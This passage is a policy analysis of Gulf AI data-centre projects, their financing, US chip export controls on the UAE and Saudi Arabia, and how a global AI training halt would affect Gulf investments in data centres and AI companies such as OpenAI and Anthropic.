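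Humain has at least one customer for a definite amount of capacity. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to add 84 MW, including 50 MW for an American company that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the rent assumed earlier, $3 per chip per hour, 50 MW would earn about $460 million a year. Without the customer's name, outsiders cannot tell whether it will train models there or serve users, so they cannot judge how exposed that income is to a training halt.

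Humain has many more partners than known tenants. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists partners including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe, xAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS). These companies would react to a halt in different ways, so the number of partners is a poor measure of demand.

- AMD makes chips and Cisco makes network equipment, and both are expanding capacity with Humain, as Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reports. As suppliers, they earn money when Humain buys. Their involvement does not guarantee that anyone will rent what it has bought.
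- AWS resells computing to thousands of businesses, most of which run ordinary software or finished AI models. Combs reports that its cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch in 2026. A training halt would probably reduce this kind of demand only slightly.
- xAI develops frontier models, so a halt could remove its reason for renting a large cluster. Humain also holds SpaceX shares because of its investment in xAI. If xAI cut back, Humain could lose rent and see its shares fall at the same time.

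### How Humain pays for it

In November 2026 Humain signed loan agreements for up to SR2.5 billion ($667 million) with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state body chaired by the minister of economy. The loans are the first under a state programme for financing AI data centres, and they follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion towards 250 MW of capacity. If Humain could not repay, another part of the Saudi state would bear the loss.

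The loans cover chips for about 25 MW, and substations and grid connections for up to 1 GW. A halt would affect these purchases very differently, because the chips age quickly and are useful only for computing, while a grid connection lasts for decades and could supply a nearby factory or desalination plant if the data centre were never built. By connecting the site first and buying most of the chips later, Humain keeps the option of building a full gigawatt while committing only a small part of the cost.

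The financing is small compared with the plans. Chips for 25 MW would cost about $750 million on the earlier assumptions, more than the two loans combined, so Humain must be adding its own money or paying less per chip. Fully equipping 250 MW would cost about $9.5 billion at Epoch AI's rate for Abu Dhabi, and the January framework would cover an eighth of that.

Aramco's $2.6 billion is the other large sum Humain can count on. With the loans, that makes $3.3 billion, enough to build almost 90 MW of data centre capacity, including the chips. At the same cost per megawatt, Humain's 3 GW target would cost about $114 billion. PIF can add more, although it wants its companies to depend on it less. Large tenants may also bring their own chips, which would cut what Humain has to pay by perhaps three-quarters.

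Humain's other two sources of money, a $2.5 billion data-centre fund and a share listing it wants by 2029, are still plans. It has not set a firm timetable or a size for the listing. A halt, or even serious negotiations about one, would make it harder to raise money from either, because investors would be buying mainly future growth. The first effect of a halt on Humain might therefore be a failed share sale, well before any tenant left.

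SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that Gulf investors can finance data centres at much lower cost than American cloud companies, whose finance chiefs are reluctant to build speculatively. Cheap state capital helps the Gulf win business, but investors who build before a tenant has signed risk not finding one, and a halt would increase that risk.

### The projects by stage

The table is current to early December 2026. Costs marked "est." use Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE and include chips. Adding the Saudi rows together could count some data centres twice, because the Nvidia chips and the chips bought with the loans may end up in the same buildings.

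| Project | Stage | MW | Date | Cost | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Under construction | 200 | December 2026 | $7.6bn (est.) | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | Announced, possibly under construction | 800 | 2028 | $30bn (est.) | OpenAI |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Announced | 4,000 | None known | $150bn (est.) | None confirmed |
| Khazna sites in Abu Dhabi and Ajman | Financed and under construction | 160 | August to December 2026 | Part of a $2.62bn loan | Unknown |
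| All existing Saudi data centres | Running | 467 | Early 2026 | Unknown | Many, mostly not AI developers |
| Oxagon, first part | Under construction | 100 | 2028 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oxagon, remainder | Announced | 1,400 | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Announced | 84 | Unknown | $3.2bn (est.) | Unnamed US company (50 MW) |
| Humain's chips and grid links | Financed | 25 (chips), up to 1,000 (grid) | Unknown | Loans of up to $0.67bn | Unknown |
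| Humain's national target | Announced | 3,000, then over 6,000 | 2030, 2034 | $114bn for 3 GW (est.) | Mostly none yet |

A halt could strand between about $12 billion and $45 billion of committed money. The low end is the sum of the first two buildings of Stargate UAE ($7.6 billion), Khazna's loan ($2.6 billion), Humain's loans ($0.7 billion) and the shell of the first Oxagon building (roughly $1 billion). The high end applies if G42 has also placed firm orders for the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE, and Humain for its 84 MW with Nvidia.

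The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 3 GW would together cost about $300 billion, so the range is equivalent to 4% to 15% of the announced plans. It is wide mainly because G42 has not published its chip orders. Even the low figure is an upper limit on losses at those sites, because buildings and chips would keep much of their value if their owners could rent them out for inference. The range will also rise quickly, by almost $4 billion for each 100 MW that G42 fills with chips.

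### What the war changed

The war with Iran has already strained these plans. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

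The state-backed companies building the campus took measures to protect their workers and continued construction at the height of the fighting, according to a September report in الاقتصادية. Humain said its own timetable had not changed.

Plans for the unbuilt part of the campus changed, according to six people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Four of them said the UAE would probably replace the single site with a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Sources also described interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

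G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. The intention to redesign is well sourced, but nobody outside the project has seen the redesign carried out.

The builders had already spent heavily on the first phase of the campus, so they carried on building it and planned some added protection. They had spent little on the other 4 GW and were free to reconsider its whole design. In a halt they would probably do the same, completing the buildings that were nearly ready and delaying or redesigning the rest. G42's public statements would be a poor guide to these decisions. Six months after the first strikes, the company was still describing steady progress while people close to the project described a different plan.

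The strikes differ from a training halt in their effect on demand. They made the Gulf a riskier place for computing but gave customers no reason to use less of it. Customers of the damaged AWS sites needed the same capacity elsewhere, and a finished data centre in Abu Dhabi could still expect tenants once it was safe. A training halt would leave every building intact but remove some of the demand for chips everywhere at once, a loss that reinforced buildings and air defences could not prevent.

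An attack and a halt also create different political incentives. A government under attack has reason to keep building to show that it will not be intimidated. A halt would probably come from an agreement that included the United States, which is the UAE's partner in the campus and home to most of the campus's customers. If the UAE kept building for training during a halt, it would put that partnership at risk.

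The redesign could change the campus's exposure to a halt. Companies can train one model across several data centres, but this requires very fast links between them and is somewhat less efficient. Inference has neither problem. Dispersal would therefore favour inference over training, and the UAE would have less to lose from a rule against large training runs. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors would have to visit many buildings instead of one site, and the UAE might be reluctant to let them into the ones inside mountains.

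## The chips and Washington's control over them

Chips are the most expensive part of a Gulf data centre, and its owner cannot buy them freely. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips that G42 and Humain want, and the US government decides whether G42 and Humain may have the best ones. Washington could therefore impose much of a training halt on the Gulf without a treaty. It has limited the Gulf's compute before, so there is some evidence of how the Emirati and Saudi governments respond.

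### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips, so a chip can travel from the factory to Riyadh without entering the United States. US export law still applies to it, because the law covers foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment, and TSMC relies on all three.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the system. Its rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If G42 sold used chips to another company in Abu Dhabi, it could need American permission. The rules also depend on the recipient's nationality, so a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips even if its data centre is in Dubai. BIS confirmed this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements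 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The law gives Washington some control over chips after delivery. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that data centres holding chips that arrived without a required licence may keep using and servicing them "until further notice". BIS evidently believes it could order them to stop. It has much less control over chips that arrived lawfully, unless the licence set conditions on the owner's use.

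### From licences to caps to deals

According to *Trump’s AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Biden administration extended its chip controls in late 2023, effectively barring Nvidia's best products from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both states had close ties with Chinese technology companies, and Washington feared that chips would reach China through them. Flagship projects in the Gulf stopped or fell behind schedule, and Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

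G42 sided with the United States. In December 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out purchases from Huawei, the Chinese company that had supplied some of its servers (Fortune, 2023). Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit its use of American technology. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) treats this as the first of three escalating concessions.

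The Biden administration published a broader limit, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It let close allies import chips freely, excluded embargoed states and capped purchases by most other countries, including both Gulf states. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it then announced large chip deals during the president's Gulf tour, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The UAE deal promised G42 far more computing power than the caps would have allowed, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes.

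The chips were slow to arrive because the 2023 licence requirement still applied. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Each company's allowance was enough for about 100 MW, or half of Stargate UAE's first phase. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

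Humain received at least some of its Nvidia chips in December 2025. Its AMD systems were serving customers by the end of August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia on an 84 MW expansion that would add about 27,000 chips, with deliveries running into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

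### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions and into one that includes many American allies. Just Security writes of "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) finds that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* supports both readings, because it keeps the licence requirement for the whole country but exempts a short list of recipients, known as approved entities. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The table adds Saudi Arabia for comparison.

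| Recipient | Needs a licence for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No end date. State-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | No, for now | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
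| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | They can apply to join the list |
| Humain and other companies in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The July rule gives them nothing |

Anthropic, in which MGX holds shares, is not on the list. State-owned companies are excluded, so government ownership does not entitle an Emirati fund to import chips.

To keep their status after 6 April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply for approval again. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), gives the deadline as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April.) The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026)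 notes that the rule does not specify what an applicant must submit.

G42 is trying to secure its access to chips after that date through preliminary talks about an American majority stake, which Bloomberg reported in September 2026. Its executives were also considering a new US-based company and had made no final decision, according to TNW. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become a US company owned mainly by US investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post. The rule does not define "U.S. company", so BIS has some freedom to judge whether a new structure is American enough.

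The deadline matters more for the later stages of Stargate UAE than for the first 200 MW, most of whose chips should arrive before April. If G42 lost its approval, OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for the site, because each has its own approval. But in the later stages the American companies might have to own the chips instead of using G42's, and would then bear more of the loss from a halt.

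Saudi Arabia's position is weaker because Humain has no standing approval and must get a licence for its advanced chips. Officials in Washington can therefore slow its expansion without changing any rule. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the UAE's terms and doubts that the difference between the two states can last.

### What the Gulf pays for access

Both companies had to accept "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in return for the November approvals. G42 runs its chips under a compliance system that it developed and the Department of Commerce approved, according to The Star's *US opens advanced chip gateway to G42* (2025). By February 2026, G42 was also building a monitoring system to American specifications. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that the monitoring system would let US officials confirm that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in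 breach of export rules.

Remote use is harder to police than smuggling, because a developer in Shanghai could train a model in Abu Dhabi without moving a single chip. AI hardware comes in racks that weigh more than a tonne, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that it was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). American export licences limited remote access, but those limits no longer apply to approved entities, according to Just Security. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes the criticism and expects the July decision to strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026). G42's monitoring system could close some of the gap, if the company keeps running it now that its imports no longer depend on licence conditions.

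Access also requires distance from China. Humain, like G42, has pledged to divest from China, according to the American Security Project, a Washington research organisation. In November 2026 the United States itself approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). That may make it harder to justify requiring Gulf companies to divest.

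The third demand is for investment in the United States. The May 2025 deal for the Abu Dhabi campus included a provision for matching investment there, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Just Security reports that the Department of Commerce approved the November chips only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The UAE's ambassador welcomed the approval in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) and listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

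### What Washington could do during a halt

Delay would be Washington's simplest tool. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) warns that advanced chips stay at peak performance only briefly and that buyers do not know how long delivery will take after approval. At the rent assumed earlier, 35,000 chips would earn about $640 million a year, so a six-month delay in filling a finished building with them would cost its owner about $320 million in income.

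BIS could leave applications for Saudi Arabia unanswered, but it would have to amend the list to withdraw privileges from approved entities in the UAE. It could do so quickly, because the law exempts export rules from the requirements for a public proposal, a comment period and a delay before taking effect. BIS issued the July rule without any of these steps.

US regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS has enforced it only for some destinations and companies since abandoning the January 2025 rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that this policy required. An administration that wanted to restrict chips everywhere could start by enforcing the existing requirement instead of writing a new one.

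Export controls work mainly on new deliveries, so stopping training on chips already in the Gulf would require other tools. The most direct would be a US law against training above a threshold, which could cover American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas. It could also cover G42 if G42 became a US company. Congress would probably have to pass such a law, since the export statute covers the movement of goods and technology rather than everything companies do with their computers.

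BIS can already blacklist a foreign company for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese organisation, even if the company has broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A blacklisted company loses access to American suppliers. BIS could apply the same sanction to any training above an agreed threshold, although companies might challenge this broader use in court.

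All these tools work only if the United States wants a halt. If it refused to join one, American control of the supply chain would protect training in the Gulf from pressure by other countries. The tools also weaken as the Gulf accumulates chips. A government that has received half a million chips has less to fear from a delay than one still waiting for its first 35,000, at least until the chips it already has become obsolete.

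### Could the Gulf become a refuge for prohibited training?

A refuge would be a country that let companies train models that a halt prohibited elsewhere. The Gulf looks like a candidate because it has electricity, money and large data centres, and because neither state is likely to be among the first to sign an agreement.

The first phase of Stargate UAE is projected to have the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips, enough for a large training run. If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, three months of training would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 40 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. This assumes the owner could take over the whole site, including the part that serves OpenAI's users.

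Staff would be harder to secure. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, while the equivalent share is more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States, according to a workforce report cited by Just Security. Foreign specialists can leave quickly, and the war gives them a reason to. But a halt would leave many of the world's best model developers unable to do their work, and the Gulf could pay them well. Americans among them would have to consider whether US law allowed them to accept.

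A refuge would also benefit from the weights of an existing frontier model, the numbers it learned in training, because starting from them is far cheaper than training from scratch. American companies may store weights in the UAE to serve customers there, and Just Security argues that the July rule makes those weights harder to protect from theft because it reduces Washington's oversight. Chinese developers openly publish the weights of strong models, so a refuge could legally start from those. TNW reports that China is considering export controls on its own models and chips, which could make its future models unavailable to a refuge.

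Without spare parts, a refuge would lose chips slowly. If 5% of chips failed each year and could not be replaced, a cluster would still have about 86% of its chips after three years. It could finish several training runs in that time, but its owner would fall further behind any country that could still buy new chips. Replacement parts for the network and cooling systems might run out sooner, and one failed switch can disconnect many working chips.

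Chinese suppliers are the obvious alternative, since the other companies that G42 has considered, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are American too (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, 2025). A test in early 2025 found that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to a note in a study of the Gulf deals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The new Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi are each worth about 2.5 H100s, so replacing one would take roughly four of Huawei's. Huawei has improved its chips since then, and the ratio for training, which the test didn't measure, could be quite different.

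The supply of Chinese chips is also uncertain. If Chinese companies still want to buy from Nvidia and AMD, their domestic suppliers probably have few top-end chips to spare for a Gulf customer. If the United States and China both supported a halt, neither would be likely to supply chips to a country where training continued. China might do so if it stayed outside the agreement, but it would have little reason to send scarce chips to Abu Dhabi when it could train the models at home.

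The two governments would also put their security at risk by hosting training that Washington had banned. In Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies" because Gulf leaders hope that American companies in the region will give Washington a reason to defend it. A government that relies on American protection against Iranian missiles is unlikely to take that risk. It would also have trouble hiding a large run from the monitoring system G42 agreed to build, if that system was working and US officials could see its data.

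A more plausible refuge would depend on a gap in the rules and on Washington's consent. If an agreement banned training only on its members' territory and the UAE did not sign, an American company could move its training from Texas to Abu Dhabi without violating the agreement. The company would bring its own staff and weights and could import chips freely under the July rule. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the ban to companies wherever they operate.

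### The 2025 caps as a test case

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest the two governments have come to a training halt. It would have limited their compute by law, for reasons of international security, and they had no vote on it. But it was less fair than a global halt would be, because the United States and its closest allies faced no cap. Officials in Abu Dhabi could object to being treated worse than Britain or Japan without objecting to limits in general.

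The UAE and Saudi Arabia kept working with Washington despite the planned chip caps. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and they offered investment before the caps took effect. In January 2025 MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate venture as one of its first investors. According to Lawfare, the UAE then pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States before the Trump administration dropped the caps. The option of buying from Chinese suppliers gave both states some bargaining power, but G42 and Humain moved further from China during this period.

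The chip industry also wanted the rule withdrawn. Nvidia publicly called it misguided as soon as it appeared, and American chip makers stood to gain customers without it. The Gulf governments therefore had allies in the United States with money at stake and easy access to the White House. They would probably have the same allies against a training halt, which would threaten chip sales everywhere.

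A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. Democrats raised the purchase at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Helberg denied that it had influenced chip policy, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

It is hard to say how much any of this helped to end the caps. The Trump administration disliked the rule for its own reasons and dropped it for every country, including those that had offered nothing. The later decisions are better evidence that concessions work, because they favoured particular buyers. The UAE gave up Huawei equipment, accepted American monitoring and promised enormous investments, and it now has better access to chips than Saudi Arabia. But BIS also credited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, and it is not obvious what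 comparable help the UAE could offer in a halt.

The two governments learned that they can negotiate American limits on their compute with Washington. Limits set by a treaty with many members would be harder to negotiate away, because China and the other parties would have to consent to any exemption for Abu Dhabi. They would gain nothing from Emirati investment in Texas and would have good reason to fear the training that an exemption allowed.

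## Shares in AI companies and data centres abroad

The Gulf states need American permission to import most advanced chips, but they face far fewer restrictions on buying shares in the companies that use them. So far the shares have been the better investment. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone in November 2026, before the first buildings of Stargate UAE had opened.

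### Who owns what

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) covers most of MGX's purchases, and Hancock covers the other Gulf investors in xAI. In May 2026, Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), also invested in Anthropic, for at least the second time, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The table lists the main purchases with a known date.

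| Investor | Company | Date | Round and company valuation | Investor's own payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | 2025 | Round at $300bn | Not public |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn round at $852bn | Not public |
| MGX | OpenAI | November 2026 | First $11bn of a round at $1.25tn | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn round at $380bn | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn round at $965bn | Not public |
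| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026 | Stock-market listing at $83 a share | Not public |
| MGX | xAI | Early 2026 | $20bn round, valuation not announced | Not public |
| Humain | xAI | February 2026 | Same $20bn round | $3bn |
| QIA | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn round at $965bn | Not public |
| QIA | xAI | December 2024 | Valuation not announced | Not public |
| Kingdom Holding | xAI | December 2024 | Valuation not announced | Reportedly $0.4bn |

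The size of a funding round is a poor guide to what one investor paid. More than two dozen investors shared OpenAI's $122 billion round, so MGX could have co-led it and still supplied only a few billion dollars.

Private investors own some Gulf holdings, which do not belong in an estimate of what the states could lose. One such investor is Kingdom Holding, which Prince Alwaleed controls. Another is Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, who bought Anthropic shares for $50 million in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

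### How MGX invests other people's money

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion. Mubadala and G42 were its anchor backers, the first large investors, who help a new firm attract others.

MGX closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Investors in such a fund promise money and pay it in as the manager finds deals. A halt could therefore strand only the money MGX has already spent, and MGX has not published that figure.

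MGX has not published how much of the $49 billion is other investors' money. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that the $49 billion came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. The sovereign funds could include Abu Dhabi's own, so the emirate's share might be small or more than half. If the fund lost $10 billion, Abu Dhabi would lose $2 billion with a 20% share and $6 billion with a 60% share. MGX would probably lose fee income too, because fund managers usually take a share of the profits.

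Not all of the $49 billion is exposed to a training halt, because the fund also holds assets that have little to do with frontier models. Its 14 companies include the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the video app TikTok, which could operate normally during a halt. Among MGX's other investments, Databricks helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with specialised models that a halt with a high compute threshold would probably not cover.

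Khazna, which owns the Stargate UAE buildings, is in the fund too. Pension funds in North America or Europe may therefore own a small part of Abu Dhabi's data centres without having invested directly in the UAE.

### Aligned and other data centres abroad

MGX's largest known deal is the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for roughly $40 billion. Tolomia (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*, dates it to October 2025. MGX's partners in the purchase were BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which includes BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. The buyers have not published how much each contributed. Such buyers normally borrow part of the price. They have since committed another $5 billion to expand the business.

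The partnership is still buying. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the partnership and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks over data centres in Australia, Japan and Malaysia worth up to $25 billion. In France, MGX plans up to 3 GW of data centre capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral.

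WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX expected the companies it invests in to have contracts for more than 8 GW of capacity by the end of 2026. That is more than the capacity of the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi and 40 times that of its first phase. But MGX owns only part of these companies, and contracts can cover data centres that have not been built yet.

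Owning data centres abroad protects Abu Dhabi against some risks it faces at home. Iranian missiles cannot reach Aligned's sites, and the sites' owners do not need export licences for chips that stay in the United States. A training halt would still reduce demand for the data centres, and an American law against large training runs would apply directly to their tenants.

Aligned's owners would probably lose less per gigawatt in a training halt than G42 would. Aligned mostly leases space and power to customers who install their own chips. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, and chips are the part of a data centre that loses value fastest.

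### OpenAI's agreements and its search for money

OpenAI has more links to Abu Dhabi than any other AI developer. It will use Stargate UAE, MGX owns some of its shares, and the emirate's government and companies are becoming its customers. WAM's *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 for the signing of four agreements.

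- The Abu Dhabi government is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits. A pilot already covers food imports.
- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala will use them to analyse investments and assess risk.
- Inception42, a G42 company, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to government, businesses and schools.

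The government and ADNOC projects run OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE. All four agreements could continue during a training halt with OpenAI's existing models, though the customers would not get the better models they presumably expect over five years. The agreements also create local demand for inference. Nobody has published how many chips they need, but work such as checking import permits is unlikely to use 200 MW.

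Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing an OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion on 6 November, and investors said that MGX and SoftBank had taken part. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion but accepted $1.25 trillion. By 12 November the round had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

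On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. A July report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September.

A halt could therefore hurt Abu Dhabi through OpenAI in two ways at once. Investors who had paid for future models would be reluctant to invest more, and if OpenAI ran short of cash, it might try to renegotiate its contracts, possibly including the one in Abu Dhabi. MGX would then have to decide whether to put more money into OpenAI, whose rent its sister company needed. So far MGX has kept investing. The March round was its fifth additional investment in OpenAI, and it invested again in November.

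### What the listings did for Gulf holdings

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at that price. The 13.4 billion existing shares were worth only $1.1 trillion, so the higher figure probably includes shares that employees and lenders may still receive. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is nearly four times the one at which MGX invested in February and about 55% above the one in May.

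The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, and an MGX spokesperson put the company's unrealised gain at about $20 billion. MGX must therefore have held at least 206 million shares, the number it would need for that gain if it had paid nothing for them. The next day the shares closed at $88.30, reducing the value of MGX's stake by at least $1.8 billion. They fell below $83 within a week, then recovered to about 45% above that level by 4 December, according to Fortune. At that price MGX's gain would be at least about $25 billion.

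MGX cannot yet turn most of this gain into cash. Lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time after a listing, cover about 15.5 billion Anthropic shares, including some that the company has not yet issued. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the release dates from the prospectus.

| Date | Shares released, up to | Running total as a share of the 15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
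| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 2% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 4% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 6% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 8% |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | 19% |

If the releases applied evenly to all holders, MGX could sell less than a tenth of its older shares by early February and the rest over the following year. Shares bought in the listing are normally free of such limits, but MGX has not published how many it bought.

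Humain's gain is smaller and harder to measure. Press reports valued SpaceX at about $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI in February 2026. If Humain's xAI shares converted at roughly the price it had paid, its $3 billion became about 0.24% of SpaceX. That stake would have been worth about $4.2 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation Hancock expected for SpaceX's listing in June. Humain has not published when it may sell. Lock-ups of about six months are common, and one that began in June would end in December 2026.

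OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Until then, MGX can sell its OpenAI shares only privately, and OpenAI's published valuation changes only when the company raises money or arranges a share sale. If a halt became likely, MGX could still be valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its accounts months later, while no buyer would pay close to that.

### How share prices anticipate a halt

A frontier developer's share price depends partly on models the company has not trained yet, so the price can fall well before a halt begins. Suppose a share is worth $100 if there is no halt and $60 if there is one. Investors who see a 5% chance of a halt will pay about $98. If governments open serious talks and investors raise the chance to 50%, the price falls to $80. An agreement would then take it to $60, so almost half of the total fall would come before anyone signed.

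This limits how much selling can protect a fund. A fund that sells at $80 avoids the second fall, but it has already lost $18 and gives up the recovery to $100 if the talks fail. Selling early helps only an investor who expects a halt before the market does. A government taking part in the talks might, but selling on what it learned there could break US insider-trading law. Other investors would also take a sale by a well-known state investor as a warning.

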